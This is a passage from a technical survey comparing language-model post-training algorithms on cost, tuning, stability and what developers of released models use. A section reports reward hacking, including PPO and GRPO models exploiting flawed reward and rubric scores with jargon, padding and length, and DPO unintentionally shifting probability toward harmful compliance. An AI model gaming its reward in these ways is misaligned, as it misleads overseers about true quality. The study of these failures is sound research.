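Wang's settings favour GIFT over plain GRPO, although he describes the compute as matched. GIFT, DAPO and GSPO drew 3,072 prompts per round and trained on 1,024 that gave a useful signal, while GRPO drew 1,024 in total. At 16 responses per prompt, the first three methods each generated 49,152 responses per round and GRPO generated 16,384. The comparison with DAPO and GSPO is fairer in this respect, but GIFT was the only method that used a reference policy, since the others had no KL penalty. The tests therefore don't isolate the effect of the regression loss.

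### Comparisons without a favoured method

In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained three small models with six algorithms, mainly to study how training changes their internal representations. They were not promoting an algorithm, so they had less reason to tune one more carefully than the rest. They also measured performance on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversations that a judge model scores out of ten. ORPO, in the last row, adds a preference term to supervised fine-tuning and needs no reference policy.

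| Training | SmolLM3 3B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.84 | 6.33 | 7.35 |
| PPO | 4.94 | 6.23 | 7.37 |
| GRPO | 4.69 | 6.36 | 7.35 |
| Offline DPO | 4.70 | 6.45 | 7.39 |
| SimPO | 4.59 | 6.62 | 7.33 |
| KTO | 4.70 | 6.31 | 7.28 |
| ORPO | 4.70 | 2.12 | 5.41 |

Apart from ORPO, no algorithm changed any model's score by more than 0.3. Each score averages only 80 answers, so if single answers vary with a standard deviation of 2.5, the average has a standard error of about 0.3. The training hardly changed the scores, perhaps because it was a single pass that adjusted only a small set of added weights (LoRA), so the results don't establish that the algorithms are equally good.

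Sinha and colleagues also didn't test online DPO. They trained DPO on fixed pairs from UltraFeedback, while GRPO sampled four responses per prompt. ORPO's learning rate was ten times DPO's, which may have contributed to ORPO's collapse on two of the models.

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) has a stricter design. It compares eight algorithms on Qwen2.5 models at four sizes from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, with the same data, optimiser and learning-rate schedule throughout, so that only the loss varies. The ranking of the algorithms changed with model size. The comparison across sizes used only GSM8K, but this result is a reason not to assume that the best method at 1.5 billion parameters will still be best at 7 billion, let alone at the size of a commercial model.

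### Models held in memory

A model in training needs much more memory than a frozen one. With the Adam optimiser and the usual mix of number formats, training takes about 16 bytes per parameter, for the weights, their gradients and Adam's running averages. A frozen model takes about 2. If every network has 7 billion parameters, the totals are:

| Set-up | Networks in training | Frozen networks | Memory |
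| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO with a reward model | Policy, critic | Reference, reward model | 252 GB |
| GRPO or online DPO with a reward model | Policy | Reference, reward model | 140 GB |
| GRPO or online DPO with a checker | Policy | Reference | 126 GB |
| GRPO with a checker and no KL penalty | Policy | None | 112 GB |

These figures exclude the memory used to generate responses and store intermediate results. The critic accounts for 112 GB of PPO's total, so removing it saves far more than removing either frozen network. GRPO and online DPO need equal amounts of memory.

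REBEL, GVPO and ReNCE also don't need a separate reference network when the reference is the policy that generated the batch. The training code only has to store that policy's log probabilities before the first update. LoRA reduces memory for every method, because most of the weights need no gradients, and switching off the added weights recovers the starting model.

### The cost of one training step

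We can compare the methods' computation by counting passes through the network. We assume that all responses have the same length, that a checker scores them with negligible computation, and that every method has a reference policy. Generating a response takes about as much arithmetic as one forward pass. Computing its probability under the reference policy takes another, and training on it takes the equivalent of about three forward passes, because the backward pass takes twice as much arithmetic as the forward one. The table gives the computation per prompt for one update.

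| | Online DPO, eight responses, one pair | GRPO, eight responses | GRPO, two responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responses generated and scored | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Responses passed through the reference | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Responses trained on | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Total, in forward passes | 16 | 40 | 10 |

Timings in *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) suggest that this way of counting is reasonable. Offline DPO trains on two responses and runs both through the reference model, which counts as eight forward passes. Supervised fine-tuning trains on one response, which counts as three, so DPO should take about 2.7 times as long. In that paper, three epochs on one H100 GPU took an estimated 32.6 hours with DPO and 11.0 with supervised fine-tuning, a ratio of 3.0. The GRPO runs used four H100s.

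Online DPO needs less than half the computation of GRPO for the same eight responses, but only because it trains on just two of them after scoring all eight. Using a DPO loss over all pairs means training on all eight, which eliminates this reduction.

The saving in time is also smaller than the saving in arithmetic, because a model generates one token at a time, which uses a GPU much less efficiently than processing a finished response. If generation were five times as slow for the same arithmetic, the totals would be 48 for online DPO, 72 for eight-response GRPO and 18 for two-response GRPO. Online DPO would then take two thirds as long as eight-response GRPO, even though it does only two fifths of the arithmetic. The difference would shrink further for agents, which may spend most of their time waiting for tools.

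Gao and colleagues measured time and memory for complete training steps with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. REBEL, iterative DPO and two-response RLOO, which all generate two responses per prompt, needed about the same time and memory. PPO and four-response RLOO needed more of both. So with the same number of responses per prompt, the choice of loss made little difference to time or memory.

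Two-response GRPO takes the least compute per prompt, but more of its groups are useless because both answers are right or both are wrong. The next table therefore gives the compute per useful prompt, assuming the training code skips the other prompts after generation.

| Chance that a response is correct | Online DPO, eight responses, one pair | GRPO, eight responses | GRPO, two responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
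| 50% | 16 | 40 | 12 |
| 10% | 22 | 46 | 19 |
| 1% | 112 | 136 | 109 |

On very hard problems, nearly all the compute goes into finding one correct answer, so the methods need almost the same amount. On easier problems, two-response GRPO and one-pair DPO need much less than eight-response GRPO, which fits the large time savings Wu and colleagues measured for two-response GRPO. But eight-response GRPO gets more training signal from each useful prompt because it also uses the other six responses.

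Online training adds the work of keeping the generator up to date. Copying the 14 GB of weights in a 7-billion-parameter model is quick on modern hardware. Waiting for the longest response in the batch usually takes longer, in both GRPO and online DPO.

### The cost of tuning

Tuning can take more compute than all of this. Each of Zhang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter runs took about 12 hours on eight H800 GPUs, or 96 GPU-hours. Searching the four learning rates separately for each of the nine algorithms would have taken about 3,500 GPU-hours, and running two more seeds at each algorithm's best rate would have added another 1,700. Zhang and Stratos trained for six days on eight A100s, or 1,152 GPU-hours. These compute requirements help explain why researchers rely on single seeds and shared settings.

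PPO needs the most careful tuning. Xu and colleagues more than doubled its score on programming problems by changing its settings. Some alternatives have less to tune. GIFT has no β or clip range, and GVPO's results changed little when Zhang and colleagues varied β. ReNCE is simpler than PPO because it has no critic, but it has a temperature, a margin, an adaptive KL penalty and three thresholds for filtering prompts. Changing one of those thresholds changed its average by four points.

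## Reward exploitation, response length and lost diversity

All of these methods make high-scoring responses more likely, so all of them can train a model to exploit mistakes in the scores. Replacing PPO or GRPO doesn't remove this danger, though it can change which mistakes do the most damage.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) gives examples of reward hacking from a model trained with PPO. Some of its answers strung aerospace terms together into near-nonsense. When a user asked how Caribbean prices compared with those in Las Vegas, the model wrote at length about Caribbean travel but never made the comparison. Researchers use the term over-optimisation when the measured reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

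### Scaling laws for over-optimisation

Asking people to judge true quality throughout training would be expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled pairs of responses, and they trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then used PPO to train a policy against each of these smaller models and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose and then fell, following

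$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})}$$

where π_init is the policy before training. The peak is at d = e^{a/b − 1}. Larger reward models had almost the same a but a smaller b, so their peaks came later and were higher. With a = 1, for example, lowering b from 0.4 to 0.3 would move the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to one of 106 and raise the gold score there from 1.8 to 3.1.

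More preference data also helped, but they found no clean formula for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the average gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

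where p is the chance that a given response is relevant to a given prompt. If p is one in a thousand, 300,000 comparisons support a KL divergence of about 6.4, and 30,000 support about 4.1. Moving further from the starting policy can't raise the limit and risks over-optimisation. Ten times as much data raises the largest possible gain by only 25%.

This limit applies to any way of using the comparisons, including DPO, so a better loss can't get around it. It assumes that nobody uses information about the rewards to choose the pairs, so it doesn't cover the case where developers keep labelling responses from an improving policy. The predicted square-root-of-log growth closely matched the results of experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, but Aouad and colleagues optimised by selecting or reweighting responses, not by training with PPO, GRPO or DPO.

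Errors in a reward model matter only when optimisation favours them, so an imperfect reward doesn't always make response quality rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that scores every response too high by the same amount still ranks them perfectly.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Overoptimisation also occurs in offline DPO, even though DPO doesn't use a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of three sizes on summarisation with DPO, IPO and SLiC, using seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with human-written ones. Win rates rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference, and the formula for PPO fitted these win rates well.

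With a weak penalty, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. IPO, whose loss has a finite target, stayed closer to the reference model and showed little or no over-optimisation at this size. Neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy at predicting preferences was a useful guide to summary quality, so developers couldn't have used either to decide when to stop training.

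The cause is partly different from PPO's. The DPO loss depends on how the winner's probability compares with the loser's, so it can fall while both probabilities fall, as long as the loser's falls faster. The lost probability moves to other responses. Razin and colleagues, in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), call this likelihood displacement and show that training a model to refuse unsafe requests can shift probability from refusals to responses that comply.

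This tends to happen when the two responses in a pair are similar. Suppose a policy multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(θ·φ) and rescales the results to sum to one, where φ describes the response with two numbers. A and B are both refusals, with φ = (1, 0) and (1, −0.2), and C is a harmful answer with φ = (−1, 1). In the only training pair, A is preferred to B. The DPO update moves θ in the direction φ(A) − φ(B) = (0, 0.2). The first number separates refusals from harmful answers, but it is the same for A and B, so its weight doesn't change. The update raises the weight on the second number, which is highest for C, so C becomes more likely relative to both refusals.

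| θ | A | B | C | DPO loss (β = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.69 |
| (0, 2) | 30% | 20% | 50% | 0.51 |
| (0, 5) | 3% | 1% | 96% | 0.31 |

The policy learns to prefer A to B, as labelled, but almost always gives the harmful answer. *Unintentional Unalignment* derives a similarity score from the model's internal representations of the two responses, and filtering out high-scoring pairs can prevent the problem.

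A falling probability for the winners isn't always a bad sign. Developers often fine-tune the reference policy on the winning responses before DPO. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the winners' average log ratio is then roughly −D_KL(π_ref‖π_θ), which starts at zero and must fall as the policy moves away from the reference. In their experiments, win rates improved for a while as this ratio fell.

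Matrenok and colleagues argue that giving each response its own target, as QRPO does, prevents probability from drifting to unseen responses. The four-response example supports this if the policy reaches its targets. When y₄ is missing from the samples, a loss on reward differences allows a policy that gives y₄ 90% of the time. Separate targets with the correct Z fix the other three probabilities at 56%, 25% and 14%, which leaves 5% for y₄.

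### What fresh samples can and can't correct

Online training largely fixes the problem in the refusal example. At the start, 18% of pairs sampled from the policy would contain C and one of the refusals. If the judge always preferred the refusal, the average update would lower C's probability from the first step.

If the judge mistakenly preferred C, fresh samples would reinforce the mistake, because C would appear and win increasingly often. Kim and colleagues prove that on-policy training improves coverage, but they assume that the labels follow the true reward. They also warn that repeated training on one AI annotator's judgements can lead to overfitting or degeneracy.

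Offline DPO has some protection against a bad reward model because it doesn't use one to score the unfamiliar responses that a changing policy produces. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), PPO over-optimised its reward model so badly that it did worse than offline DPO. Online DPO lacks this protection, so it is more exposed than offline DPO to errors in the reward model, though less exposed to likelihood displacement.

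Correcting the reward model requires new labels from a more reliable source. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this over four rounds of PPO with a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, they used a 7-billion-parameter gold model to label the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions, then trained a new reward model. Over-optimisation decreased but didn't disappear, and most versions of the method gained little after the third round. Training the reward model on the labels from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones. Restarting the policy from the original model in each round was the most robust choice, because policies that had over-optimised early often failed to recover.

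### Recent tests with online methods

GRPO can exploit a flawed reward quickly. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), the measured reward of a model trained with GRPO on legal reasoning rose from −0.35 to −0.09 between steps 15 and 45, while its accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33%. After all 476 steps, accuracy on a larger set was 43 points lower than before training. The answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

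Breaking the reward into explicit criteria doesn't prevent reward exploitation either. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) studies rewards based on rubrics, or lists of criteria for judging an answer. On medical questions unlike those in training, the gold score and the rubric score rose together until about step 240. The gold score then fell from its peak of 31.2%, while the rubric score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

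The choice of policy-gradient algorithm can affect how vulnerable a model is to reward hacking. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares GRPO, DAPO and RLOO under a deliberately extreme reward that a fixed template could exploit. With an 8-billion-parameter model, RLOO did much more damage than GRPO or DAPO. With a 2-billion-parameter model, DAPO was about as vulnerable as RLOO, and only GRPO was clearly more robust.

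RLOO's weakness may arise because its advantages grow with the size of the reward. If one response in a group of eight gets a reward of 100 and the rest get 0, its advantage is 100 under RLOO but only 2.65 under GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation. But DAPO also divides by the standard deviation, so this can't be the whole explanation.

REBEL and GVPO should be about as vulnerable as RLOO, since all three make essentially the same update on fresh samples. Online DPO limits the effect of one huge score because a pair's weight can't exceed β. This limit wouldn't help if the reward model often ranked bad responses first. The study didn't include online DPO, so this comparison is based only on the formulas.

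### A larger β

A stronger KL penalty, the obvious remedy, seems to work mainly by stopping the policy sooner. When Gao, Schulman and Hilton varied the penalty in PPO, the gold score at a given KL divergence didn't change, so stopping an unpenalised run at the same divergence would have worked as well. They caution that the result may depend on other settings. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), which proposes a different remedy, reports that PPO with a KL penalty gained less because the penalty restricted exploration.

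A penalty that adapts during training looks more promising. Umer and colleagues' GPRL uses a controller that raises β and reweights the aspects of quality when one of them starts to dominate. With the controller, win rates stayed within about half a point of their peak through the fifth epoch. Without it, they were 8.7 points lower by then with an 8-billion-parameter preference model and 10.9 points lower with a 2-billion-parameter one. The controller changed β and the quality weights at the same time, so these runs don't show how much of the benefit came from β. Setting it to intervene too readily gave worse results than turning it off.

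A larger β in an earlier stage of training can even make reward hacking worse later. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that conservative offline DPO amplified reward hacking when reasoning models were then trained online.

### Response length

Length is the easiest shortcut to measure, and responses can become either too long or too short. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained a model on mathematics using online DPO with a frozen reference policy, its responses became extremely short and its accuracy fell. Early in training, the model's shorter answers were more likely to be correct than its longer ones, so the policy could learn to favour brevity rather than correctness.

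The validation reward fell along with the response length, so the policy wasn't exploiting the checker. This looks more like a failure of optimisation than reward hacking, the term Lanchantin and colleagues use.

Updating the reference along with the generator prevented the collapse, and the responses then gradually became longer. This is surprising because a moving reference restrains the policy less than a frozen one. The link between short answers and correct ones explains why the responses shrank, but not why updating the reference helped. Faster training also increased the risk of collapse.

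Responses to ordinary requests grew longer during online and semi-online training with a reward model, because the model scored longer responses higher. Lanchantin and colleagues addressed this by selecting checkpoints by length-normalised reward, which generalised well to their benchmarks. This method picks a better model from the run, but training still rewards longer answers.

Length penalties have had mixed results. Rafailov and colleagues added one to DPO and found that it changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but didn't prevent over-optimisation, and may have made it worse. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* found that models trained using PPO with a length penalty still exploited the reward in other ways, such as giving overly cautious answers.

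Switching to a preference model does not solve the problem either. In Umer and colleagues' tests with 8-billion-parameter judges, replacing the reward model with a general preference model increased SPPO's average length from 1,948 tokens to 2,385 and GPO's from 1,969 to 3,249, while both methods' length-controlled win rates fell. GPRL averaged 1,600 tokens with the same preference model, but normalising all aspects of quality together instead of separately raised its average to 2,104.

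Matrenok and colleagues looked for length bias by comparing the implicit rewards of a model's responses with their lengths. Longer responses had higher implicit rewards after training with DPO or SimPO, but QRPO and REBEL showed hardly any such trend. SimPO shortened responses overall, but its trend was as strong as DPO's. All four methods used scores from ArmoRM, a reward model trained to counteract length bias. Matrenok and colleagues conjecture that turning these scores into preferences loses the correction.

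That explanation fits REBEL better than QRPO. The main comparison used the models trained on Magpie-Air, where QRPO in effect also learned from wins and losses. QRPO's advantage there may come from giving each response its own target.

A model with less length bias by this measure can still write long answers. QRPO's Llama model trained on UltraFeedback won 65.6% of its AlpacaEval comparisons before the correction for length and 49.8% after, which suggests that the judge was rewarding long answers.

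### Entropy collapse and unstable training

Entropy measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are. Two equally likely tokens have an entropy of 0.69, while a 99% to 1% split has an entropy of 0.06. In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs, entropy fell sharply with semi-online DPO, online DPO and GRPO, even though the average response length stayed stable. Low entropy makes a model's answers to the same prompt more alike, which slows learning because DPO and GRPO learn from the differences between answers.

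Only offline DPO showed no collapse in entropy, but this may be an artefact. Lanchantin and colleagues measured entropy on the training responses, which in the offline run came from the starting model rather than the policy being trained. Entropy fell less on ordinary requests than on mathematics problems, perhaps because the reward model can give good answers different scores, whereas the mathematics checker only marks answers right or wrong.

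The KL-regularised objective doesn't require this much loss of diversity. Under π*, two correct answers with the same reward keep the same relative probabilities as under the reference policy, so if one was twice as likely as the other before training, it should still be twice as likely afterwards. But the KL penalty was weak in all of these runs, because GRPO's β was only 0.001 and online DPO's reference kept moving.

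Lanchantin and colleagues tried to prevent the collapse by adding an entropy term to DPO, testing four coefficients from 0.0001 to 0.0005. None reliably kept entropy stable throughout online training, and the researchers left the problem for future work.

They had more success with sudden failures, in which DPO training diverged without warning. The remedy was to increase epsilon, a small constant in the Adam optimiser. Leaving out its bias corrections, Adam changes each parameter by

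$$\text{learning rate}\times\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

where m is a running average of the parameter's gradient and v a running average of its square. If the gradient is a steady 10⁻⁶, the fraction is 0.99 with the usual epsilon of 10⁻⁸, so even a tiny gradient produces a nearly full-sized step. With 10⁻⁴, the value they used for mathematics, the fraction is 0.01. When gradients are close to zero, much of what remains can be noise, and a larger epsilon keeps Adam from amplifying it. Training converges more slowly as a result, but Lanchantin and colleagues say that a higher learning rate or a looser limit on gradient size can compensate.

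## What developers of released models have used

Most published comparisons of these methods use models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, but companies have used several of the methods on much larger models. Cohere trained the 111-billion-parameter Command A with contrastive policy gradient (CoPG), and NVIDIA used reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO) for two of its three Llama-Nemotron models. Moonshot trained the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 with a squared loss derived from mirror descent.

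### How the three losses handle the partition function

All three losses are close relatives of methods from the research literature. Flet-Berliac and colleagues introduced CoPG in 2024. Write R for the penalised reward, r − β log(π_θ/π_ref). For k responses to a prompt, *Command A* (2025) gives the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CoPG}}=\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i>j}(R_i-R_j)^2$$

At the KL-regularised optimum, every R equals β log Z(x), so the partition function cancels from each difference. The loss is GVPO's multiplied by 2k/(k − 1), so, like GVPO's, it is equivalent to RLOO on fresh samples, as Cohere also notes. Cohere uses the same loss offline.

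NVIDIA introduced RPO in its 2024 report on Nemotron-4 340B to restore the size of the reward difference, which DPO discards. RPO compares the preference that the policy implies, p, with the preference that the rewards imply, q:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RPO}}=q\log\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p},\qquad p=\sigma\big(h_\theta(x,y_w)-h_\theta(x,y_l)\big),\quad q=\sigma\big(\eta\,(r_w-r_l)\big)$$

Apart from a constant, this is the DPO loss with q as a soft label, and Z cancels as in DPO. The loss is zero when the gap in implicit reward is η times the gap in actual reward, so its optimum is the KL-regularised optimum for a penalty of β/η.

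Moonshot's loss keeps Z and approximates it. Du, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, fit each response separately, minimising the square of r − τ log Z − τ log(π_θ/π_old). Here τ plays the part of β, and π_old is the policy at the start of the round. They either estimate τ log Z from the sampled rewards or replace it with their mean, r̄. *Kimi K2* (2025) uses the mean:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Kimi}}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(r_i-\bar r-\tau\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^2$$

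The mean is close to τ log Z when τ is large and too low otherwise. In the four-response example with τ = 0.5, the mean is 0.425 and τ log Z is 0.60, so the target probabilities sum to 1.41 and the policy can't reach them all.

Expanding the square shows what the approximation does. With h_i = τ log(π_θ/π_old) and d_i = h_i − r_i, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Kimi}}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(d_i-\bar d)^2+\bar h^{\,2}$$

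The first term is GVPO's loss up to a constant factor. In a large group sampled from π_old, h̄ is −τ D_KL(π_old‖π_θ), so the second term adds a penalty for moving away from the sampling policy. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026) studies this side effect.

The table shows where each loss would settle in the example after one fully solved round, with β or τ at 0.5.

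| Loss | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoPG, or Kimi's loss with the exact Z | 56% | 25% | 14% | 5% |
| Kimi's loss with the mean reward | 49% | 27% | 17% | 7% |
| RPO, η = 3 | 90% | 8% | 1% | 0.1% |

Moonshot's version is a little more cautious in each round. Like REBEL and GVPO with a moving reference, it doesn't limit the total movement.

NVIDIA's actual settings are far from those in this example. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) reports β = 0.00001 and η = 3 for its 49-billion-parameter model. As in Gao and colleagues' chat run with REBEL, β is so small that the implicit rewards barely affect the loss. Under the formula above, a pair's weight would stay near β(q − ½) throughout training, which is 0.07β for a reward difference of 0.1, 0.47β for a difference of 1.2, and never more than 0.5β. RPO at these settings is in effect a policy gradient on capped reward differences,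 so it must be mainly the learning rate and the number of steps that keep the policy near its starting point.

### Which method for which reward

Cohere's pipeline is the most elaborate. Cohere trained separate expert models for code, safety, mathematics and other areas, averaged their weights, and then trained the merged model further on human preferences. Several stages use self-improving robust preference optimisation (SRPO), another method from Cohere researchers. SRPO trains two policies together, one to answer the prompt and the other to revise the answer. The first learns to give answers that the second can't improve.

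NVIDIA's LN-Nano, LN-Super and LN-Ultra models have 8, 49 and 253 billion parameters respectively. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the Allen Institute for AI's open models, which go through DPO on contrasting pairs before reinforcement learning.

| Model and purpose | Feedback | Method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Command A, instruction following | Human ratings, reward model | SRPO, offline |
| Command A, tool use | Majority vote of annotators | CoPG, offline |
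| Command A, code | Share of tests passed, preference pairs | CoPG, offline |
| Command A, mathematics | Human preferences, or correct against incorrect answers | Preference pairs, offline |
| Command A, safety | Pairs that reward helpfulness | IPO, offline |
| Command A, final polish | Reward model, automatic checks | Offline SRPO alternating with online CoPG |
| LN-Ultra, scientific reasoning | Llama 3.3 70B compares answers with the known solution | GRPO |
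| LN-Super and LN-Ultra, instruction following | Checker | RLOO |
| LN-Super, chat | Reward model | Online RPO |
| LN-Ultra, chat | Reward model | GRPO |
| Kimi K2, all tasks | Checkers, judge models, its own pairwise verdicts | Squared loss |
| Olmo 3, preference stage | Contrasting pairs | DPO |
| Olmo 3, reinforcement learning | Verifiers | Modified GRPO |

LN-Super was trained with preference losses for chat and policy gradients for tasks with checkable answers. Olmo 3 roughly follows the same division, but the other models don't. For chat on LN-Ultra, NVIDIA "followed the same process" as on LN-Super but used GRPO instead of RPO. Cohere used offline pairs for mathematics and reserved online CoPG, its closest method to a policy gradient, for the final stage of training on human preferences.

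Moonshot used one loss for everything. On creative writing and open-ended questions, Kimi K2 compares its own responses in pairs against written rubrics, and the resulting scores go into the same squared loss as the results of a unit test. Moonshot keeps updating the judge on tasks with verifiable answers, in the hope that this also improves its judgement of the others. (*Kimi K2* calls this judge a critic, but it isn't a value model of the kind PPO uses.)

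Apple's 2024 report on its foundation models describes another combination, mirror descent with leave-one-out estimates. The method uses RLOO's advantage estimate but limits each update with a KL penalty towards the policy that generated the samples, instead of PPO's clipping. It follows the gradient of the objective rather than fitting the policy to the objective's optimum, so it doesn't involve the normalising constant Z.

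None of these recipes trains a critic. The Allen Institute's earlier *Tulu 3* trained one because it used PPO after DPO, but Olmo 3 replaced PPO with a version of GRPO. This version drops the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, and uses DAPO's higher upper clip limit and token weighting. It also discards groups in which every response earned the same reward.

Cohere and Moonshot also added ordinary supervised training to their reinforcement learning losses, evidently because a KL penalty wasn't enough on its own. Moonshot mixed in a hand-picked dataset so that the model wouldn't forget that material or overfit to the training tasks. Cohere did much the same for code and in the final polishing stage, where it also penalised changes from the reference policy with a squared term.

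### How fresh the samples are

These runs are often only approximately on-policy. For LN-Ultra's reasoning stage, NVIDIA sampled 1,152 responses per round, 16 for each of 72 prompts, and used them for two updates. It generated the responses in 8-bit arithmetic, which was 1.8 times as fast as 16-bit, but trained in 16-bit. The 8-bit and 16-bit versions of the model assign slightly different probabilities to the same text, so even the first update used samples from a slightly different policy.

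Olmo 3's recipe corrects for this sort of mismatch with truncated importance sampling, which multiplies each token's contribution by its probability in the training code divided by its probability in the generation code. The ratio is capped so that a few tokens can't dominate the gradient.

Moonshot's training of Kimi K2 has a different source of staleness. Some attempts at long tasks take far longer than the rest, so Moonshot pauses them and resumes them in the next round. The beginning of such a response therefore comes from an older policy than its end. Copying new weights to the generators takes less than 30 seconds, even for a model of this size.

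NVIDIA's training of LN-Nano was semi-online at most. It ran two rounds of RPO, each with up to 400 updates on a fixed set of the model's own responses. Cohere alternated between offline and online training, and found that this helped avoid regressions and reduce reward hacking. This result fits the finding that fresh samples alone don't protect a policy from errors in its reward model, although Cohere gives no figures for the benefit.

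### The comparisons that developers report

The largest published gain is from LN-Super, whose Arena-Hard score rose from 69.1 to 88.1 after two 500-step rounds of online RPO. It also improved on every other benchmark NVIDIA used except IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions. These gains are relative to the same model before training, so they reflect the reward model, the prompts and the fresh samples as much as RPO. A GRPO run on the same prompts would have separated RPO's effect from the others, but NVIDIA used GRPO for preference optimisation only on LN-Ultra, a model five times as large, for 30 steps.

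LN-Nano went through rounds of RPO to improve its instruction following. Its IFEval score with reasoning off rose from 69.9% to 82.1%, but its score with reasoning on fell from 51.6% to 47.1% on the first half of the 2025 AIME. That half has only 15 problems, so the fall may be noise.

NVIDIA also found that training LN-Super for either instruction following or conversation could make it worse at the other, so it merged checkpoints and chose a compromise. As in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, what the reward measures seems to have mattered a great deal, and a different loss would not have removed the conflict.

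Cohere compared four preference losses for instruction following and found that SRPO worked better than SLiC, IPO and DPO. For safety, DPO and IPO performed about equally, while SLiC struck a worse balance between refusing too much and too little. *Command A* doesn't give scores for either comparison, so the size of the differences is unknown.

Du and colleagues compared their loss with ReST, which trains only on the better samples and never makes the worse ones less likely. Their loss needed fewer samples than ReST to learn. This result, like RLOO's lead over RAFT, supports learning from bad responses, but GRPO and DPO also learn from them.

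In their other comparison, they shortened a reasoning model's answers. A version trained with their reinforcement learning method and a length penalty solved 60.8% of the 2024 AIME problems with an average of 3,272 tokens, and used tokens more efficiently than a version trained with DPO. The DPO pairs had the shortest correct answer as the winner and longer answers as losers. These pairs were fixed before training, so this is another comparison of online training with offline DPO.

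None of the three companies reports testing its own loss against PPO or GRPO on the same large model. An obvious reason is that a matched comparison would have needed the compute for a second run. LN-Ultra's reasoning stage took about 140,000 H100-hours, roughly 1,500 times as many as one of Zhang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter runs.

### Reasons for the choices

Cohere, NVIDIA, Moonshot and Apple each used a method that their own researchers had developed. This suggests that several of these losses work well enough and that developers prefer the one they know, since more companies would probably have borrowed a loss that was clearly better. Moonshot, for example, reused the k1.5 algorithm for Kimi K2 and added a token budget for each task, the supervised loss, and a sampling temperature that falls during training.

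Existing software probably also affects which method developers choose. For LN-Ultra's reasoning stage, NVIDIA had to adapt its training code to run GRPO on a model with an irregular architecture spread over 576 GPUs. Using GRPO again for a short chat stage may then have been easier than getting RPO to run at the same scale, but this is a guess, as NVIDIA doesn't give its reason.

*Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes using CoPG to train a model to raise the ratings that a judge model gives. The paper lists several reasons for this choice: the method accepts any numerical reward, needs no critic, is less sensitive to its settings than PPO, and converges faster than DPO or IPO. The first two follow from the formula, but the others are empirical claims and might not hold for a different model or task.

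The companies that publish their methods are also an unrepresentative sample. Most of the models described here have publicly available weights, and the developers of the strongest closed models generally don't disclose their loss functions. Even open developers may announce a model before explaining how they trained it. When Kimi launched the 2.8-trillion-parameter K3 in July 2026, it left the training details to a separate technical report.
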